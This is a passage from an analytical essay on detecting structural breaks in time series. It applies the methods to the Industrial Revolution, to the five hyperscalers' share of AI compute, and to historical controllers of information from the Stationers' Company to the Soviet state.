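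Whether a series shows a break also depends on the curve the researcher fits to it. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876 when measured against exponential or linear growth, but none when measured against a hyperbola, a curve on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Any curve that fits the past better leaves less of the present to explain, and a researcher who tries enough curves can usually find one that removes the break.

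### Testing whether one line fits the whole series

Econometricians, who have worked on this problem since at least the 1960s, compare whole stretches of a series instead of single values. The oldest standard method is the test that Gregory Chow published in 1960, for cases where the researcher knows the date of a possible break. The researcher fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The test is whether they fit so much better that chance is an unlikely explanation. The documentation of the statistics program Stata gives the formula, here in slightly different notation:

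F = [(S − (S₁ + S₂)) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (N₁ + N₂ − 2k)]

S is the sum of the squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of observations in the two periods. k is the number of quantities that define each line, which is two for a straight line (the starting level and the slope).

Suppose the share of a country's newspaper readers held by its largest owner was 10, 11, 13, 13 and 15 per cent in five successive years. A new owner then took over, and the next five values were 17, 20, 22, 26 and 28. The line for the first five years rises by 1.2 points a year and the line for the last five by 2.8. The squared errors around each line add up to 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The squared errors around a single line through all ten values add up to 14.4. The numerator is therefore (14.4 − 1.6)/2, or 6.4, and the denominator is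 1.6/6, or 0.27, so F is about 24. If nothing had changed and the usual assumptions about random errors held, F would exceed 5.14 only one time in twenty, so the test rejects a single straight line.

But these ten values also fit steady growth of about 12 per cent a year. When the researcher repeats the calculation with the logarithms of the shares, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line, F is about 1.9 and the evidence of a break disappears. The researcher was right to reject a rise of a constant number of points a year, but that doesn't show that the new owner changed anything.

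Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a test for a break at a known date may pick up a change that happened at another time. A researcher who tests for a break in 2022 and finds one could be detecting a change from 2018. Testing the date where a graph seems to bend is no better, because noticeable bends in random data will often pass the test.

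The econometrician Donald Andrews dealt with this in 1993 by calculating the statistic for every plausible date and taking the largest. The largest of many values is high even when there is no break, so it needs a higher threshold than a statistic for one date fixed in advance. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Researchers first test whether there are any breaks, usually up to five. If there are, they compare one break with two, then two with three, until an additional break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1 per cent threshold for each of the five tests, which keeps the risk for the whole sequence to 5 per cent at most.

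Even the higher threshold can be too low. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture for economists, tests a model of American output with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic is 27, just above the 1 per cent threshold of 26.72, and the standard approximation puts the probability of such a value without a break at 0.008. But when Hansen applies the test to many simulated series that contain no break, about 11 per cent produce a value at least as large, so the evidence for a break is not strong after all. The same data do give strong evidence of a change in volatility, with a simulated probability of practically zero. Output became much steadier from about 1983. One method gives a 90 per cent confidence interval for the date of that change of just three quarters, all in 1983, while another gives an interval from the end of 1980 to the end of 1993. The evidence for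 a change can therefore be strong even when its date is uncertain by more than a decade.

Recent changes are the hardest to detect. A line fitted to two or three values is weak evidence of a new trend, so researchers usually don't test for breaks near either end of a series. According to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), the vast majority of tests in econometrics exclude these dates. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15 per cent. In an annual series from 1990 to 2025, that excludes roughly the last five years, so the test cannot find a break at the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Under this rule, a researcher would have to wait for the 2028 figure to test for a break after 2022.

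In 2003, Andrews proposed a test for a break at the end of a series. It compares the errors in the last few observations with those in every earlier stretch of the same length, and calculates how often the earlier errors were at least as large. This requires many earlier stretches. An early result may also change as data come in. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* tracks tests for a slowdown in Canada after 1990, and finds that the conclusions varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised the figures and added new observations.

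### Dating the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is a good test case for these methods because hardly anyone doubts that it transformed Britain. "Comparing with the power shifts of industrialisation and after" covers its social consequences, including its effects on wages and votes. The narrower question here is whether the economic figures contain a break and, if so, when.

In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. The size of the nineteenth-century economy was not in dispute, so slower growth up to that point meant that Britain must have been richer in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, and some of the growth must have happened earlier. The revolution began to look like a gentle acceleration, whereas the traditional view was that growth began with industry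 around 1800.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992, in "Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution", that national totals were the wrong place to look. Totals average a few fast-changing industries and regions with many slow ones, and they miss changes in how people worked and who did the work, including the growing use of women's and children's labour. Suppose, for example, that one industry makes up a tenth of the economy and grows by 5 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. The whole economy then grows by 1.4 per cent. After fifty years, the industry makes up about 44 per cent of the economy, which now grows by about 2.7 per cent. The country has changed greatly, even though both parts of the economy kept growing at a constant rate and overall growth rose only gradually.

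Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, revised in 2024, move the start of growth back further still. They estimate productivity, meaning how much an economy gets out of its workers, land and equipment, for England from 1250 to 1870. For most of that period the best records concern wages and population, and the method relies on these. When land is fixed, more workers mean less land for each and so lower wages. The simplest version of their model is

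w = φ + a − αl

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant and α measures how strongly extra workers depress wages. The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives 0.70. If population then rises by 10 per cent and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7 per cent to offset the pressure.

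England in 1630 had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown in more than three centuries. After that, population and wages rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the probability that growth began in each decade from 1550 to 1800. The most likely date is 1600, but the probability is spread over many decades. In the simplest version of their model, there is a 60 per cent chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680.

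They put the second break, in 1810, into the model themselves to represent the Industrial Revolution, so their results are no evidence that something changed in that particular decade. The size of the acceleration is an estimate, and it varies a great deal with the model:

| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade, about 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
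| Capital added, importance of land constant | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, importance of land allowed to fall after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Horses needed pasture and firewood needed forests, but steam engines burned coal, so land became less of a limit on production. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in land raised output by 0.54 per cent before industrialisation, but by only 0.29 per cent by 1860. Once the model includes this change, much less of the growth is left to be explained by productivity. But output still grew explosively. In the model, more of that growth comes from production depending less on land, so a reader who saw only the 2 and 5 per cent could easily underestimate the Industrial Revolution.

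The change in energy has no obvious date either. In figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce from the historian E. A. Wrigley, coal supplied about 11 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 50 per cent in 1700, 79 per cent in 1800 and 92 per cent in 1850. Total energy use grew 28-fold over the same period. The country did not switch from land to coal in any single decade, but its economy became much less limited by its fields and forests. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a break in power over information just because nobody can name the year, especially if the conditions for holding power have changed, as in criteria 5 and 6. The lack of a date is a more serious problem for criterion 1, because someone has to decide where the earlier trend ends.

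### Testing the five hyperscalers' share of compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. ("Measuring who controls compute and data today" covers how Epoch AI estimates ownership.) Their share rose eight points in seven quarters, or about 4.6 points a year, but neither of the two methods can show that this rise is a break.

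AI Impacts' formula requires the growth rate before the jump, but the series starts in 2024. Epoch AI has data on some chips from 2022, but it tracks Google's only from 2023 and found that totals based on less than a year of past data were unstable. One could run a Chow test on the eight quarterly values, fitting one line to 2024 and another to 2025, but it would show only whether 2025 departed from 2024, not whether either year departed from the decades before. It is also uncertain how much the concentration rose. If the five companies were the largest holders at the end of the period but not at the beginning, the five largest in early 2024 held more than 63 per cent, and the top five's share rose by less than eight points.

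Even with a longer series, the test would still be limited because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The five companies can gain at most another 29 points, which is 6.3 years of growth at 4.6 points a year. If they acquired every AI chip in the world next quarter, AI Impacts' formula would give a discontinuity of about six years, below its threshold of ten, so the test could not detect a smaller gain either.

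One remedy is to replace the share with the odds (the companies' capacity divided by everyone else's), which have no upper limit. The odds grew from 1.7 to 1 at the start of the series to 2.4 to 1 at the end, or about 23 per cent a year. To be ten years ahead of that trend, the next quarter's share would have to reach about 95 per cent. A share that high is possible, but the trend is still based on two values less than two years apart. If the odds had been growing by only 5 per cent a year over a longer period, a share of about 80 per cent would be enough.

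## Comparing with earlier controllers of information

Estimates of who owns AI chips go back only a few years, so a longer comparison has to draw on older means of informing people. Four kinds of earlier controller make this possible: churches and crowns that supervised copying and printing, telegraph companies and news agencies, telephone and broadcasting monopolies, and one-party states. For each, the relevant questions are what it controlled, how large its share was, how far it reached, what it could not see or do, and which of four functions it combined. Those functions are making material, selecting it (which includes withholding it), delivering it, and observing what particular people send, read or say.

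### Church, crown and the Stationers' Company

Before printing, people copied every book by hand. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates that book production in Western Europe grew by about 1 per cent a year over thirteen centuries. Monasteries seem to have mattered most in the early period, while universities and laypeople dominated later medieval demand. The estimates do not include a figure for the Church's share, which would depend on who counts as holding control. An abbot could refuse to have a text copied in his own monastery. The pope could condemn it everywhere, but he needed bishops and princes to enforce the condemnation.

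The Church controlled doctrine more firmly than it controlled copying. It trained the clergy, decided what they taught and delivered it from pulpits across Western Europe. It also observed people through confession, which from 1215 it required of every adult at least once a year. But the rule of secrecy forbade priests to repeat what they heard, so no bishop could compile the confessions of a diocese.

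In England, Queen Mary's charter of 1557 allowed only members of the Stationers' Company of London, a trade guild, and holders of a royal licence to print for sale. Apart from the royal licensees, the company's legal share of English printing was therefore 100 per cent. Members needed the company's permission for each work, and entering the work in its register secured them the exclusive right to print it.

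Its actual control was much weaker. The charter's preamble promised a remedy for "seditious and heretical books", and many historians have concluded that the crown granted the monopoly in return for policing. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts this. In 1558 Mary had to issue another proclamation against heretical books, some of them printed secretly in England. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth, confirmed the charter with its praise of Catholic doctrine intact, which suggests that neither side took the preamble very seriously. Elizabeth made a church commission responsible for licensing books, but from 1557 to 1571 only about 50 of some 1,600 entries in the register recorded an official licence. Most censorship happened after publication, through treason laws and proclamations against particular books.

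In 1577 London had close to 200 printers, but royal privileges gave at most ten members of the Stationers' Company control of the most profitable texts, including Bibles, law books and school grammars (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*). John Wolfe, who led the printers without privileges, went to prison in 1582 for insisting that anyone could print a lawful book. He later admitted his error and received membership of the company and a share in one of the privileges as part of the settlement. In May 1586 the privileged stationers told the queen's council that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print. Seven weeks later, the court of Star Chamber ordered owners to register their presses, confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and required the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London to inspect works before publication. The company's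 wardens could seize and break up illegal presses.

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* went further and was meant to reduce the number of master printers to twenty and of type founders to four. The twenty did not include the printers of the king and the universities, according to EBSCO's summary of the act. The act remained in force until 1695, apart from a gap between 1679 and 1685 (Kazan, 2023, *Forces Behind the Demise of the Licensing Act*).

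If the twenty masters had divided the trade equally, the HHI would have been 500, far below 1,800, the level above which American regulators now consider a market highly concentrated. But the index would not have measured the bishops' power to stop any of the twenty from printing a book.

### Competing printers and the Reformation

The licensing laws show that rulers wanted few printers, but not that the number of printers mattered. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) tested this in German-speaking Europe, where political authority was divided and the number of printers varied from city to city. Using data on all known books and pamphlets from the region between 1450 and 1600, over 108,000 publications, they asked whether cities with more printing firms just before Martin Luther circulated his theses in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant material.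 The comparison covered more than 190 cities and towns, of which 55 had printing before 1517, and half of those 55 had no more than two firms.

For most religious publications, no catalogue recorded whether the author was Protestant or Catholic. In *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), a draft marked as preliminary, Dittmar and Seabold inferred this from the titles, which were often longer than a modern tweet. They took 459 authors whose religion was known and estimated which phrases distinguished Protestants from Catholics. "Sermon on the" was typical of Protestants, and "sacrament of the altar" of Catholics. The model classified 86 per cent of these authors correctly and did about as well on authors left out of the estimation. But titles can mislead. The draft's English example of a Catholic title, a confession of the "catholike olde belefe", is by John Old, a Protestant exile.

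An additional printing firm in a city before the Reformation was associated with about 20 per cent more Protestant content afterwards, allowing for the size and composition of the city's earlier output. The main difference was between cities with two or three firms and those with one or none. The association was also stronger in cities under a feudal lord than in self-governing ones. Dittmar and Seabold suggest a commercial reason. A town's only printer usually worked for the city council, and councils at first opposed the reformers. In a city with several printers, one typically had the council's orders, so the others had less to lose by offending it.

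But a city that welcomed new ideas might have attracted both printers and Protestants. To separate the two explanations, Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, used the deaths of working master printers in the decade before the Reformation to predict how many firms a city had, then related that number to later religious output. A death often dissolved a partnership or a cartel and weakened the dead man's firm, and competitors moved in. If the timing of deaths was unrelated to a city's appetite for reform, the competition that followed can show the effect of competition itself. They report that this analysis confirms the relationship.

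It is less certain that competition favoured Protestant ideas in particular. In the 2017 draft, cities with at least two firms produced 231 per cent more Protestant material and 156 per cent more Catholic material than cities with one. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but that does not show that the two effects differ. Part of the effect may be that competing printers printed more of everything and sold it more cheaply. In an article for the London School of Economics, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25 per cent when another firm entered.

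The amount of Protestant printing also doesn't measure what people believed, although cities with more of it were more likely to pass laws reforming churches, schools and poor relief. Still, this is unusually good evidence from before modern times that concentration affects content, and that a local monopoly could hold back a movement even where nobody had banned its books.

### Western Union and the news agencies

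*Revolutions in Communication* (2023), a media history, reports that more than 500 telegraph companies appeared in the United States, then competed and merged until Western Union had a national monopoly by 1866. Osborne, in *Western Union absorbs US Telegraph*, calls it a "virtual monopoly". Neither gives an exact share. FRED's *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States* records 5.9 million messages in 1867 and 18.7 million in 1876, an increase of about 14 per cent a year. Even the 1876 figure is only two telegrams for every five Americans. Most people therefore sent none in a given year, and Western Union could not have learned much about them from telegrams.

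Western Union affected ordinary readers mainly through the Associated Press (AP), an association of newspapers that gathered news and shared it among its members. AP sent its reports over Western Union's wires at favourable rates, and in return its members stayed away from rival telegraph lines. A new newspaper without AP membership had trouble getting any national news. Kovarik (2023), in *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, counts AP as a monopoly in its own right and argues that it held back competition among newspapers. AP made and selected the news, while Western Union delivered it and could read everybody's telegrams. Together they covered all four functions, though they had separate owners and each needed the other.

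The presidential election of 1876 gave AP and Western Union a chance to use this position. The Republican Rutherford Hayes and the Democrat Samuel Tilden both claimed victory, and the outcome depended on disputed returns from a few states. According to Lasar (2011), AP constantly published propaganda for the Republicans, and Tilden's supporters named it the "Hayessociated Press". Democrats also accused Western Union of letting Hayes's allies read Democratic telegrams, but the company insisted that it kept all messages "strictly private and confidential". Western Union had a motive to help the Republicans, who had granted almost 130 million acres of land for railways and telegraphs.

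The two companies had a motive and an opportunity to change the result, but that does not show that they did. Applying Dahl's measure would require estimating Hayes's chances if AP had reported evenly and nobody had read the Democrats' telegrams. He won by a single electoral vote, so a small effect would have been enough, but so would many other small influences. The episode is good evidence that a message carrier allied with a news supplier can take sides, but not of how much effect that has.

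The largest arrangement of the period by territory was a cartel of European news agencies. In 1870 Havas of Paris, Reuters of London and Wolff of Berlin agreed to divide the world between them. Reuters received the British Empire and much of East Asia, Havas France and other Latin countries, and Wolff Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. They shared or later reassigned some territories, and the Associated Press's New York branch joined as the partner for the United States. Each agency gathered news in its own territory, exchanged it with the others and had the exclusive right to sell the combined service in that territory. The system lasted, with changes, until 1934.

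A newspaper in Bombay or Buenos Aires could therefore get most of its foreign news from only one wholesaler. Kent Cooper, who ran AP in the cartel's last years, complained that readers abroad learned about the United States mainly through reports of lynchings and strange crimes. His account is not neutral, because he wanted to sell AP's service in those countries, but the contracts did let the agencies choose which American news readers there received. The agencies' power ended at the newspaper office, where an editor could leave out a Reuters report, rewrite it or send a correspondent. Reuters also had no way of knowing who read the result.

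### The Bell System and the broadcasters

Telephone companies had large market shares but little control over content. The Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), began as a patent monopoly. Thousands of competitors entered after the main patents expired in the 1890s, and by 1907 Bell had only about half of American telephones. By the late 1930s it had about four-fifths, and practically all long-distance lines. Around 1930 the United States had more than half the world's telephones and Bell had roughly three-quarters of those, or about two-fifths of the world total. Bell remained dominant in the United States until 1984.

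Bell's business records showed who called whom long-distance and for how long. It could also listen to calls, and between 1964 and 1970 AT&T secretly monitored some 33 million long-distance calls to find people evading charges. But Bell did not compose the conversations, and as a common carrier it had to serve customers whose opinions it disliked. At times it tried to combine more functions. AT&T controlled Western Union from 1909 to 1913 and owned a New York radio station from 1922 to 1926. If it had kept both, one company would have carried most of the country's long-distance messages and made some of its broadcasts.

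Broadcasters had the opposite combination. The BBC, which began in 1922, made programmes, decided who could speak and transmitted the result. It was Britain's only licensed television broadcaster until 1955 and its only licensed radio broadcaster until 1973. But at first it had to buy its news from the agencies and, to protect newspapers, could not broadcast any before seven in the evening. During the general strike of 1926, it kept the leader of the opposition off the air under government pressure.

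Even so, the BBC did not have every listener. In the 1930s many people tuned in to Radio Luxembourg, whose transmitter was outside British jurisdiction, especially on Sundays, when the BBC's programmes were solemn. Licence records showed which households had a radio but not what they listened to, so when the BBC began systematic audience research in 1936, it had to ask people what they listened to.

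The United States left broadcasting to private companies, and a few of them still came to dominate it. In the late 1970s ABC, CBS and NBC together had about 90 per cent of evening television viewing. With equal shares of 30 per cent each, the HHI would have been about 2,700. A network paid for programmes, chose which to show and supplied them to affiliated stations across the country. It did not own most of those stations, and an affiliate could decline a programme. It also did not know who its individual viewers were, because the national ratings, on which advertising prices depended, came from meters in fewer than 2,000 homes.

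Americans also read newspapers and listened to the radio, so any one network's attention share, as Prat measures it, was probably well below 30 per cent.

### States that owned press, post and archives

One-party states combined more functions than any of these companies. In the Soviet Union, the party and the state ran the newspapers, the news agency, the publishing houses and the radio, and from 1922 a central censorship office, Glavlit, checked printed matter before publication. Millions of homes had a loudspeaker wired to a local relay station, with no tuning dial, so listeners could turn the programme down but could not choose another. The state also ran the post and the telephones, and from 1938 to 1960 the ministry in charge of the police controlled the state archives. The same government could therefore decide what people heard, open their letters and restrict who could check its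 account of the past.

Such a state's share of legal public communication was close to 100 per cent. Some of its methods were similar to those the Stationers knew. A Romanian decree of 1983 required owners to register their typewriters with the police, much as the English decree of 1586 had required owners to register their presses.

East Germany shows that a state could watch its people closely and still fail to control what they learned or know what they believed. Its security service, the Stasi, left about 111 kilometres of files, and people could never be sure that their letters and phone calls were private. (How many people the secret police needed is covered in "Checking whether those in control still depend on many people".) Yet most East Germans could watch West German television, and many did so every evening. In the Soviet Union, the authorities jammed foreign radio stations with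 limited success, and readers passed around typed copies of banned books. People who assumed that someone was listening also hid what they thought. As James Scott argued about slaves and serfs, outward agreement can be poor evidence of belief in such conditions, even for the rulers.

### Testing Innis, Starr and Wu on the cases

The Canadian economist Harold Innis offered the best-known theory of why such concentrations form and decline, mainly in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951). A group acquires what he called a *monopoly of knowledge* when it controls a medium that others cannot easily obtain or use. Durable media such as stone and parchment favour institutions that preserve traditions over long periods, while light media such as papyrus and paper favour the government of large territories. Innis argued that each monopoly provokes competition from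 another medium, usually at the edges of the society it dominates. The monks' monopoly relied on parchment, for example, and cheaper paper helped universities, merchants and eventually printers to bypass it.

Buringh and van Zanden's finding that demand for books moved from monasteries to universities and laypeople is broadly consistent with this account. So is the history of the telephone, a new medium that came from outside the telegraph monopoly. According to ETHW's *Western Union*, Alexander Graham Bell offered his patent to Western Union, which turned it down and built its own telephone system, then gave up that business in 1879 because Bell's patents were stronger.

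Innis's theory explains why a new medium threatens those who already hold power over information better than it explains who will control the new medium. The printers in the cities Dittmar and Seabold studied all used presses and paper, but what they printed varied with the number of competing firms. Radio served a commercial network in New York, a public corporation in London and a party in Moscow.

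The sociologist Paul Starr argues in *The Creation of the Media* (2004) that political decisions were the main influence on how the media developed. In his account, governments at formative moments make *constitutive choices*, such as whether to subsidise newspapers through the post or who may own a telegraph, and later events make these choices hard to reverse. The United States left the telegraph to private companies, while Britain transferred it to the Post Office. American campaigners sought a similar transfer but failed. The two countries divided in a similar way over radio.

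The theory can be tested if it predicts that countries which make different political choices end up with different degrees of concentration. Without such a prediction, a sceptic could object that it can never be wrong, because some political decision precedes every arrangement. The prediction fits printing well, since England's laws aimed to limit the number of master printers to twenty while the divided German lands had no common limit. It fits the telegraph badly, since Britain's Post Office and America's Western Union became near-monopolies within a few years of each other. Concentration was likely under either policy because a second network of wires is expensive and a network is worth more to each customer when it reaches more people. The political choice mattered more for who could give the monopolist orders, which was a minister who answered to Parliament in Britain and the company's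 directors in the United States.

Political choices can also have effects that nobody intended. Deazley cites historians who regard the charter of 1557 as an ordinary favour to a guild that had been asking for one since 1542. The stationers presented themselves as guardians against sedition only later, when it helped them defend their privileges. Explaining the charter's effects as a deliberate political choice would probably overstate what Queen Mary intended.

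In *The Master Switch* (2010), the American legal scholar Tim Wu describes a recurring sequence he calls the Cycle. Enthusiasts open up a new medium, a company or cartel closes it and makes it more reliable and more controlled, and eventually an outsider opens it again. The American telegraph, whose 500 companies became one, fits the first half almost perfectly. The telephone is a good example of an outsider becoming the next monopolist. According to *Revolutions in Communication*, some of the campaigners who had fought Western Union helped create the telephone system, which also came to rely on patents and market manipulation.

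But the telephone also began closed, under Bell's patents, opened in the 1890s and then closed again. British radio had only a brief open period before the BBC. Printing fits Wu's account even less well. In Dittmar and Seabold's draft, close to 40 per cent of the European cities with printing had a single firm and just over 20 per cent had five or more, and this distribution stayed stable throughout the sixteenth century. Printers repeatedly formed cartels, but deaths and disputes kept breaking them up. Printing equipment cost several years of a skilled worker's wages, far less than a national network of wires.

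Wu's sequence therefore seems to describe American networks with high fixed costs better than it describes information industries in general. Researchers can still use it when studying a new industry, by checking whether entry is becoming more expensive and whether a firm's service improves as more users join. But it doesn't prove that a closed industry will open again, because Wu derived it from a handful of American cases that overlap in time and sometimes involve the same companies.

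### Past peaks and joined functions

The table lists the cases together, but their shares have different denominators, so the rows are not a ranking. A legal share of all printing, for instance, measures something different from 80 per cent of telephones.

| Holder and period | Peak share | Functions joined | Reach | What it could not see or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church, before 1517 | Near-monopoly of religious doctrine; share of books unknown | Making, selecting, delivering, observing through confession | Western Europe | Compile what people confessed |
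| Stationers' Company, 1557–1695 | Almost all legal printing | Making, selecting | England | Stop secret presses and smuggled books |
| Western Union with AP, from 1866 | Virtual monopoly of telegraph traffic | All four, but divided between two organisations | United States | Learn about the majority who sent no telegrams |
| Havas, Reuters and Wolff, 1870–1934 | Near-monopoly of agency news from abroad in each territory | Making, selecting | Much of the world | Decide what newspapers printed |
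| Bell System, late 1930s | About 80% of telephones | Delivering, observing | United States | Choose what callers said |
| BBC, 1922–1955 | 100% of licensed broadcasting | Making, selecting, delivering | United Kingdom | Know what each household heard |
| ABC, CBS and NBC, late 1970s | About 90% of evening viewing between them | Making or buying, selecting, delivering through affiliates | United States | Know who was watching, beyond a sample |
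| Soviet state, 1920s–1980s | Nearly all legal media, post and telephones | All four | One country, with influence over allied states | Keep out foreign radio, or see private beliefs |

Shares of 80 per cent or more are not new. Several earlier holders had nine-tenths of one channel in one country, so a company with that share today does not meet criterion 2 (a share above the historical peak). The threshold for share of attention is also high. By 1939 roughly 70 per cent of British households had a radio licence, and the BBC was the only licensed broadcaster they could hear. The BBC's share of attention could not have exceeded that reach, so a modern company in Britain would need a share above about 70 per cent for it to be certain that it had passed the BBC.

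The comparison changes when shares are measured against the world's population. No national broadcasting monopoly could reach most of the world's people, and Bell's two-fifths of the world's telephones served a small, mostly American minority. A present-day firm could therefore have a smaller share than the BBC once had and still select what far more people see. Whether that exceeds the earlier peak depends on whether the question is about the freedom of people in one country or the number of people subject to one holder. Both questions are reasonable, and a judge should say which one they are answering.

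Criterion 3 concerns joint control, and a claim to novelty under it has to be narrow. The Soviet state combined making, selecting, delivering and observing, so it is false to say that nobody had done so before. Adding "across many countries" to the claim does not help much, because the medieval Church performed all four functions from Portugal to Poland. During the First World War, Britain cut Germany's overseas cables, and its censors read and stopped telegrams on British lines, including many between neutral countries. It also produced propaganda for foreign newspapers and in 1916 secretly helped to finance a takeover of Reuters. Moscow guided the media of allied governments in Eastern Europe, and those governments' security services shared some of their records with Moscow.

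Each of these precedents had a different limit. The Church's priests knew their parishioners but could not pool what they knew. British censors saw the messages of the small group of people who sent telegrams abroad, and learned nothing about what everyone else was reading. The Soviet Union depended on foreign parties and police forces that sometimes had aims of their own. None of the three could record what each reader had looked at and use it to choose that reader's next item, in dozens of countries at once. A priest could do something similar for a few hundred parishioners, by preaching on the sins he had heard about that week. A company or state that did it for hundreds of millions of people, with material it had made itself, would be doing something that none of the three achieved.

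## Comparing with the power shifts of industrialisation and after

The earlier controllers of information set a standard for how much power one holder can have, but they are less useful for predicting who will have that power in fifty years. Many writers on AI turn to the Industrial Revolution for that. The comparison covers several changes that had different winners, took different lengths of time and probably had different causes, and most of them concerned wages, votes and markets more than information. People often combine these changes to argue that, because wages rose and the vote spread after machines had at first enriched their owners, the gains from AI should eventually spread too.

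### From workers to factory owners

Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a Manchester cotton mill, published an account in 1845 of English workers who stayed poor while their employers grew rich. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that the statistics broadly support him. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. The yearly growth rates place the pause more exactly:

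| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Most of the gains from industrialisation went to owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Landowners' share fell too. By 1900 labour's share had returned to its original level, so the shift and its reversal together took about a century.

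Allen explains both with a model in which capital and labour are poor substitutes. He estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, so when labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, firms use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. New machines and the towns that grew up around them therefore needed more capital and workers together. Capital was scarce, so the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent to over 20. Owners saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century there was enough capital to equip the workforce, and further improvements in technology raised wages as well as output.

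The recovery in this model depends on the low elasticity. If machines could easily have replaced workers, adding more machines would have kept raising the owners' share instead of stopping its rise.

Bouscasse and colleagues explain the stagnant wages without any shift towards owners. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, a rise of about 10.4 per cent a decade. With land as scarce as it was before industrialisation, that growth would have cut wages by nearly 7 per cent a decade, more than the slow productivity growth before 1800 could offset.

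The two explanations overlap. When Allen reruns his model with a constant population, wages rise almost in step with output and the pause disappears. But he points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with output, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. Bouscasse and colleagues offer a possible answer, since in their model extra workers depress wages less once production relies less on land.

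Bouscasse and colleagues also disagree with Allen about when wages stagnated. They mainly use the economic historian Gregory Clark's series for unskilled builders, whose wages stagnated in the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800. In Allen's figures, the stagnation begins in 1800. Allen rejects the price index behind Clark's series, but reports that even Clark's wages show a pause, with a smaller shift from labour to capital.

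Profits would be the best evidence, but nobody recorded them for the whole economy. Allen calculates them as what is left of national income after wages and rents, so if he has underestimated wages, he has overestimated profits. A second calculation, which takes property income from tax returns, shows labour's share falling from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Bouscasse and colleagues do not measure profits but assume that competition makes employers pay workers for what they add to output, which they admit is a strong assumption for early England. A shift of income from workers to owners therefore seems likely, but it may have been smaller than Allen's main figures suggest.

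National averages also don't show who lost most. Wages for workers as a whole were rising by the mid-nineteenth century, but *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester, many of whom worked 18 hours a day for collapsing pay after factories mechanised their trade.

### From landed elites to voters

In 1830, only 2–3 per cent of the English population could vote, and apart from Liverpool the big industrial cities outside London had no members of parliament of their own. The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave such cities seats and extended the vote to middle-class householders and some tenant farmers. The electorate grew to 4–6 per cent of the population.

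The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 and 2001 that elites extend the vote when they fear a revolution. The poor are usually too scattered to threaten anyone, but occasionally they act together. The elite could then buy them off with lower taxes or cheaper bread, but everyone expects it to withdraw such concessions once the threat has passed. The right to vote is a more believable promise because it is harder to take back and gives its holders a say over later policy.

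Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this on the Swing riots, an uprising of English farm labourers that lasted from August 1830 to the spring of 1831. The riots peaked between two general elections, and the second was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They asked whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more reformers in 1831, allowing for how many they had elected in 1830.

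On the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains between the elections. But restless districts might have turned to reform anyway. The riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots each place would have. This separates the effect of the riots from that of local discontent only if travel time affected the vote solely through the riots. Sevenoaks is close to London, so places near it may also have heard more about the capital's politics. Controlling for the 1830 result removes any influence London already had by then.

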